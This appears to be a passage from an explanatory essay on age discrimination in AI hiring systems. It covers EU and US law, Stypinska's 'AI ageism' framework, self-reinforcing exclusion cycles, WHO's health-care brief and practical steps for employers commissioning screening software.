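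An applicant has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to get when the applicant sees only a rejection email. In *Meister* (2012), a software developer in her forties asked a German company whom it had hired instead of her and why. The Court held that EU anti-discrimination law gave her no right to know, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against the employer. A company that won't explain its screening system takes a similar risk.

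### The AI Act and the use of age data

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk if it targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Vendors will have to manage risks, document the system, and examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, including age discrimination. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

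These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Until then, the discrimination directive and data protection law are the main constraints.

The AI Act covers age, unlike New York's audit law, but it sets no maximum gap in results between age groups and doesn't require vendors to publish selection rates. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept a test that used only two broad age groups.

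Data protection law allows employers to test whether a hiring tool discriminates against older women. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids the use of special categories of data, such as ethnicity, health and religion, and the AI Act adds a narrow exception for detecting bias. Age and sex aren't in these categories, so an employer can compare older women with younger women and with older men under the ordinary rules. The employer needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest in checking for discrimination, and has to tell applicants about this use of their data. It should also limit access to the ages and delete them when it no longer needs them. Testing for discrimination based on a combination of age and disability is harder, because disability data usually count as health data.

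The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they have legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose ranking determines which resumes a recruiter opens. Having a recruiter merely click "confirm" is unlikely to exempt the process.

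| Regime | Is age covered? | Test or defence |
|---|---|---|
| ADEA, open use of age | Yes, from 40 | Age was the decisive cause; the employer may show that it is a genuine job qualification |
| ADEA, neutral practice | Yes, from 40, but not for outside applicants in the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits | Significant impact, specific practice and causal link; the employer may prove a reasonable factor other than age |
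| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | Yearly audit by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| California | Yes, from 40 | Business necessity for neutral practices; bias testing counts as evidence |
| Colorado, 2024 AI law | Yes | Reasonable care; check the current version and start date |
| Connecticut | Yes, through general discrimination law | Using AI is no defence |
| EU directive, open use of age | Yes, at any age | Legitimate aim with appropriate and necessary means, or a genuine job requirement |
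| EU directive, neutral practice | Yes, at any age | Particular disadvantage; the employer may show a legitimate aim with appropriate and necessary means |
| EU AI Act | Yes, through checks for unlawful bias | Duties for vendors and employers from 2 December 2027; no set limit on the gap |
| GDPR | Age data may be used to test for bias | Lawful basis, notice to applicants and limits on access and storage |

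## The wider critique: ageism in digitalised societies

A screening system can select older and younger applicants at the same rate and still leave an employer with few older staff. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, including 50 who are over 50, and the system selects 20% of each age group. The adverse impact ratio is 1, but the shortlist contains 190 younger people and ten older ones. If a third of the local people who could do the job are over 50, older people were already heavily underrepresented among the applicants before the system scored anyone.

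Researchers who study ageing argue that such a system can be part of an ageist process even if its decisions are even-handed. The employer may have written an advertisement that put older people off, or chosen an online test that many of them abandoned. Selection rates compare only the people who got past those obstacles. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) make a similar criticism of fairness measures in general, arguing that researchers often define fairness at a single moment and ignore the conditions that led to a decision and its later effects. *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* likewise proposes judging the course of events that a system sets in motion, not just whether it reaches a target.

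### Five levels of AI ageism

The sociologist Justyna Stypinska developed this argument for age in *AI ageism*. She uses the term for practices and ideologies in the field of AI that exclude older people, discriminate against them or neglect their interests and needs. In her view, the usual word "bias" reduces a social problem to a technical one. She distinguishes five levels, shown here with examples from hiring:

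| Level | What it covers | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and data | Age bias in models and datasets | A model trained on very few people over 50 |
| People in the industry | Stereotypes held by those who build AI | A product team that assumes older people won't use its software |
| Public discourse | Debates about AI that ignore older people or describe them in clichés | A diversity policy that mentions only gender and race |
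| Effects on groups | Automated decisions that harm older people, including people who never use the system themselves | Software that rejects applicants who don't know it exists |
| Exclusion as users | Products that older people can't use or don't want to | A timed test that works only on a phone |

Her evidence is strongest on algorithms and data. Besides the work on sentiment analysis by Díaz and colleagues, she cites a 2021 test in which commercial programs recognised facial emotions best in people aged 19 to 31 and worst in those aged 61 to 80. Yoti, which estimates people's ages from their faces, trained its software on people aged 13 to 60, and the software's errors were largest for those aged 50 to 60. These results matter for software that analyses video interviews, but they don't show how a model scores a resume.

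Stypinska illustrates attitudes in the technology industry with Mark Zuckerberg's remark in 2007, when he was 22, that "young people are just smarter". In a 2018 survey of American technology workers, 76% said that ageism exists in their industry. In a British survey, technology workers said they had first experienced ageism at 29 on average, compared with 41 in the wider workforce. The British comparison is weaker than it looks, because a workforce with few people over 50 will report few first experiences at that age, and some respondents may have been treated as too young. Stypinska thinks it plausible that the same attitudes affect the industry's products, but the surveys can't show that because both concern how technology firms treat their own staff.

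On public discourse, she relies partly on the count of AI ethics guidelines discussed earlier, in which few documents had substantial content on age. She adds that a 2021 European Commission call for research on AI bias referred mainly to gender and race.

There is less evidence on group effects. It includes the age limits on Facebook job advertisements, but her banking example is hypothetical. In that example, a lender's model might link older age to more frequent defaults, leading the lender to offer older borrowers fewer mortgages.

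As evidence that older people are excluded as users, she cites a Norwegian survey in which 74% of people over 70 were unaware of the algorithms used by online platforms and search engines, compared with 15% of people in their thirties. She also mentions "I may be old, but I'm not an idiot", a Spanish petition against banks' neglect of older customers that more than 600,000 people signed. The petition is good evidence of anger about digital services, though not about AI in particular.

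Stypinska acknowledges that her examples are sometimes fragmentary and that the links between the levels still need systematic testing. Her framework is therefore useful as a list of places to look for ageism, but an employer can't use it to work out which level does the most harm.

### How exclusion can reinforce itself

Chu and colleagues offer an explanation of how these problems feed one another. Their model has four parts:

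1. Representation: people see older adults as ill or bad with technology.
2. Design: developers therefore leave them out of research and testing.
3. Technology: the resulting products suit older people badly or deal mainly with illness, and the data they collect say little about healthy older people.
4. Allocation: older people have less access to useful technology and use it less.

Low use means less data about older people, and it also seems to confirm the original stereotype, so the cycle starts again.

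Suppose a vendor makes a timed phone game to assess applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs and tests it on its own staff, who are all under 35. The game has small text and requires fast swiping. In the first year, 40% of applicants over 50 give up, compared with 10% of younger ones. The system selects 20% of those who finish, whatever their age. The vendor then adjusts the game using data from the people who finished, which makes it suit older players even less. Some older people hear about the game and don't apply the next year. Each year, 800 younger people start the game, 720 finish and 144 are selected.

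| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants over 50 who start | 200 | 150 |
| Applicants over 50 who finish | 120 | 75 |
| Applicants over 50 selected | 24 | 15 |
| Over-50s as a share of the new training data | 14% | 9% |
| Adverse impact ratio among those who finish | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adverse impact ratio among those who start | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The vendor notices that few older people use its product, concludes that they aren't interested in this kind of work, and tests the third version on young staff again. An auditor who counts everyone who started would find much of the problem, but neither ratio includes the 50 people who no longer apply.

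Chu and colleagues have evidence for individual steps of the cycle, but they don't measure the complete cycle. For example, they cite a survey of 17 European countries in which 52% of people aged 65 and over, and 92% of those aged 80 to 84, did not use the internet. But few people in their eighties apply for jobs, and many applicants of 55 have used computers at work for decades. The cycle may therefore be weaker in hiring than in health care.

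The gap may also narrow as people who grew up with computers get older. The Oxford Institute of Population Ageing's *AI Inclusion A New Challenge for Ageing Societies* cites an American poll in which 55% of older adults had used interactive AI, such as a voice assistant. AGE Platform Europe (2024), a network of older people's organisations, warns against assuming that the problem will solve itself. It says EU-wide data on how people over 74 use new technology are almost impossible to obtain. Experience with today's technology also may not help someone use a product that nobody their age has tested.

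### Structural ageism in big data

The problem in the warehouse example can arise without anyone disliking older people. Andrea Rosales and Mireia Fernández-Ardèvol call this kind of problem structural ageism. According to the summary of their 2019 article on big data in *AI ageism*, the most ageist practices in designing such systems involve unrepresentative data, particularly ways of recruiting participants that tend to leave out older people. For example, a vendor that finds its testers through a phone app will miss people who rarely install apps, and collecting more data through the same app won't correct this.

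In a 2020 article, Rosales and Fernández-Ardèvol also argued that software developers, who are mostly young men of high social status, build their own prejudices into algorithms. This claim is harder to establish than one about a sample's age distribution, because an auditor can check the distribution quickly but can rarely trace a line of code to somebody's attitude.

### The WHO's brief on health care

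WHO's *Ageism in artificial intelligence for health* (2022) applies similar reasoning to medicine. Older people are probably the largest group of patients in many countries, but the data used to train medical AI often exclude them. A program trained mostly on data from younger patients may misdiagnose older ones.

WHO also criticises developers for designing technology "on behalf of older people instead of with older people". Well-meaning developers can still misjudge how older people live and what they want from a device. If hospitals then make the device standard, patients have to adapt to it.

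WHO is also concerned that remote monitoring could replace visits from younger carers, because contact between generations is one of the most effective ways to reduce ageism. Something similar could happen in hiring. A recruiter who meets a capable 60-year-old at an interview may become less prejudiced, but is less likely to meet one if software has already rejected most applicants of that age. This is speculation, since WHO's brief doesn't test the idea even for health care.

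WHO makes eight recommendations. According to Healthcare Innovation's *WHO Releases Policy Brief on AI and Ageism*, they include designing AI with older people, employing data scientists of different ages and collecting data from all age groups.

### What the AGEAI project has found

Stypinska and colleagues are now testing her framework in a project called AGEAI. According to the University of Brighton, one of the institutions involved, the project covers health care, hiring, transport, face recognition and credit scoring, and is due to end in February 2027. Stypinska's 2024 project overview, which is also titled *AI ageism*, lists Germany, Spain, Britain and the Netherlands as the countries studied, while Brighton lists Poland instead of the Netherlands. The overview describes the results as preliminary.

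The findings published so far mostly concern government policy. In *AI Development and Aging Populations*, Stypinska, Rosales and colleagues (2024) examined policy documents from all five countries and from international bodies such as the EU and UNESCO. The documents described AI as a source of future economic growth but largely left out people outside the labour market. Some countries explicitly tried to consider older people, while others did very little. The published summary doesn't identify which countries did better, so it contains no separate finding for the Netherlands.

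Sourbati and Stypinska (2025), in *Upskilling the old, a quarter-century on*, looked more closely at the AI strategies of Germany, Spain, Poland and Britain. These strategies often portrayed older people as slow to learn and vulnerable to technology, but also as a growing market for it. They treated AI literacy as a skill that users either have or lack. Sourbati and Stypinska object that AI can affect people who never use it. Their point holds in hiring, where a course in using chatbots won't help an applicant whom a hidden system has ranked 300th.

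Rüya Koçer, a co-author of the 2024 policy study, has also simulated an automated decision system. Koçer's *SAILS Lunch Time Seminar* (2024) at Leiden University reported, as its main result, that different age categories could produce opposite outcomes without changing the system's overall performance. This fits the earlier example in which dividing applicants at 40 hid a large penalty for people in their 50s.

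None of these studies tests a real hiring system. They show that governments stereotype older people in their strategies or leave them out, but this is weak evidence of what a vendor's software does.

### Does the critique add anything to "biased data"?

The critique sometimes leads to different predictions from the simpler account that models learn from biased data and that better data would fix them. This is a reason not to dismiss the critique, as a sceptic might, as a complicated way of saying the same thing.

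In *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) interviewed five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as if they were people, and asked them to guess the age or gender of fictional characters from their digital habits. The chatbots often declined to guess gender and warned about bias, but they readily guessed age. *AI avoids sexism, but still discriminates based on age*, a summary from UOC, the Catalan university where Fernández-Ardèvol works, reports that they wouldn't guess the gender of a heavy Instagram or TikTok user but assumed this person was younger than someone who follows political debates on Facebook. When describing their own features, the chatbots also emphasised creativity and learning for young people, and care and simple explanations for older people.

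Biased text alone does not seem to explain why chatbots stereotype age more than gender, because both kinds of stereotype are common online. Fernández-Ardèvol thinks the people who design and train chatbots have learned that sexism is wrong but not that ageism is. This supports Stypinska's claim that attitudes in the industry matter.

The evidence is inconclusive because TikTok use may predict age better than gender, in which case guessing only age would be reasonable. A better test would use habits that predict both equally well. The sceptic could also defend the theory by counting the feedback that developers use to train chatbots as more biased data. But the theory would then include the developers' judgments, which is most of what the critics are asking for.

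The critique is stronger when the data are accurate but the system's goal disadvantages older people. WHO gives the example of a program that allocates treatment by how many years of healthy life the treatment would add. Such a program favours younger patients even if every prediction is correct. An employer could create the same problem by ranking applicants by how long they are likely to stay. If a 62-year-old plans to retire at 67, a forecast of five years may be accurate, so the employer would need to change the goal, rather than improve the data, to help this applicant.

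The accounts also differ on what happens after a repair. Correcting the data once should be enough if they were the only problem, but if exclusion reinforces itself, the gap will return as older people abandon the test or stop applying. An employer can check this by tracking applicants' ages and completion rates for several years after a repair. The critics aren't alone in predicting that the gap will return, since Fabris and colleagues describe feedback loops in hiring without a theory of ageism. Chu and colleagues add the claim that leaving older people out of design helps to drive the loop. A vendor could test this claim by developing two versions of an assessment, one with older testers and one without, and assigning applicants to them at random.

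Almost anything can count as evidence for the critique, which is a weakness. Chu and colleagues object both that developers ignore older people and that they make too many health products for them. Both complaints can be true, because a developer who thinks of older people only as patients will make only health products for them and overlook their other needs. But a critic who counts both neglect and attention as signs of ageism needs another way to tell when a product is acceptable, such as asking older people whether they want it.

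### Are older people one group, and what about the young?

Much of the critics' evidence puts everyone over 60 or 70 in one group, although they recognise that this group is diverse. Stypinska calls older people extremely heterogeneous, Chu and colleagues reject the idea of a uniform group in decline, and a Council of Europe report recommends considering age together with sex, disability, migration and other traits. A 61-year-old software engineer looking for work has little in common with an 84-year-old who has never been online, and a remedy for one may be useless or insulting to the other. An employer that offers every applicant over 50 a "simplified" form, for example, would be acting on the stereotype it wants to avoid.

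The objection about young people is more serious. Stypinska's definition and WHO's brief cover only older people, but a hiring model can also penalise a 22-year-old for a short work history that is irrelevant to the job. The critics could answer that young people are well represented among developers and users, so the cycle that Chu and colleagues describe doesn't apply to them. That explains why the theory concentrates on older people, but it doesn't justify leaving young people out of an audit. AGE Platform Europe's *Action Plan on Ageism*, by contrast, proposes measures to protect all generations.

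### Choices for someone commissioning a system

An employer can act on the theory without accepting all of it. Three decisions matter before the employer signs the contract: whom to consult, how people can apply without the software, and who can complain.

Employers should begin consulting older people before choosing a product. Gallistl, Berridge and colleagues (2025), in *The AI-aging-enterprise*, warn that projects involving older people in design sometimes overlook how little power those people have compared with the company. People who are asked only about text size can't object that a phone game is an unnecessary test for a warehouse supervisor. Employers should ask whether each test is necessary, pay participants for their time, and tell them what changed as a result.

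The employer also has to recruit the right people for the trial. Its older staff have already got through its hiring process, so they are the least likely to reveal what stops others. Former applicants who gave up are more useful, and the employer should contact them by telephone as well as online. The group should include people in their 50s and 60s, women and men, and some applicants under 25. If a problem would stop one in ten older applicants, a trial with five older applicants has a 41% chance of including someone it stops, and a trial with 20 has an 88% chance. A trial of this size can find obstacles but is far too small to measure selection rates.

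Applicants also need a way to apply by telephone, on paper or in person. Gallistl and colleagues ask whether older people can really refuse AI and still get help from a person, and the same question applies to job applications. An online test is reasonable for a data analyst, who will work on a computer all day, but much less so for a cleaner. Offline applications should have the same deadline and criteria as online ones. Recruiters shouldn't see how someone applied, because a paper form could become an age cue.

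The employer should then compare selection rates for the two routes. If it normally selects 20% of applicants but rejects all 30 who applied by telephone, the probability of that happening by chance is about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). Differences in qualifications could also explain the result, so someone should read those 30 applications.

A complaints procedure that relies on individuals will miss most age discrimination, because a rejected applicant can't see the pattern across decisions. Unions and older people's organisations should be able to complain on behalf of a group and ask for selection and completion rates by age. People who abandoned the application should have the same right to complain as those who finished it. The procedure should also cover complaints that don't depend on comparing groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes in the wider debate.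 An applicant of any age can reasonably object to losing a job over something irrelevant, even if the system treats every age group the same way.

Whoever handles complaints needs the authority to reverse a decision. Gallistl and colleagues describe an American case in which a subsidiary of the country's largest health insurer told employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had projected. This left employees little room to correct mistakes, and patients sued. An employer can avoid a similar situation by letting the person who reviews complaints put an applicant back on the shortlist without the vendor's approval. The contract should also require the vendor to keep and hand over the scores, the reasons for rejection and the records of unfinished applications, since nobody can investigate a complaint without them.
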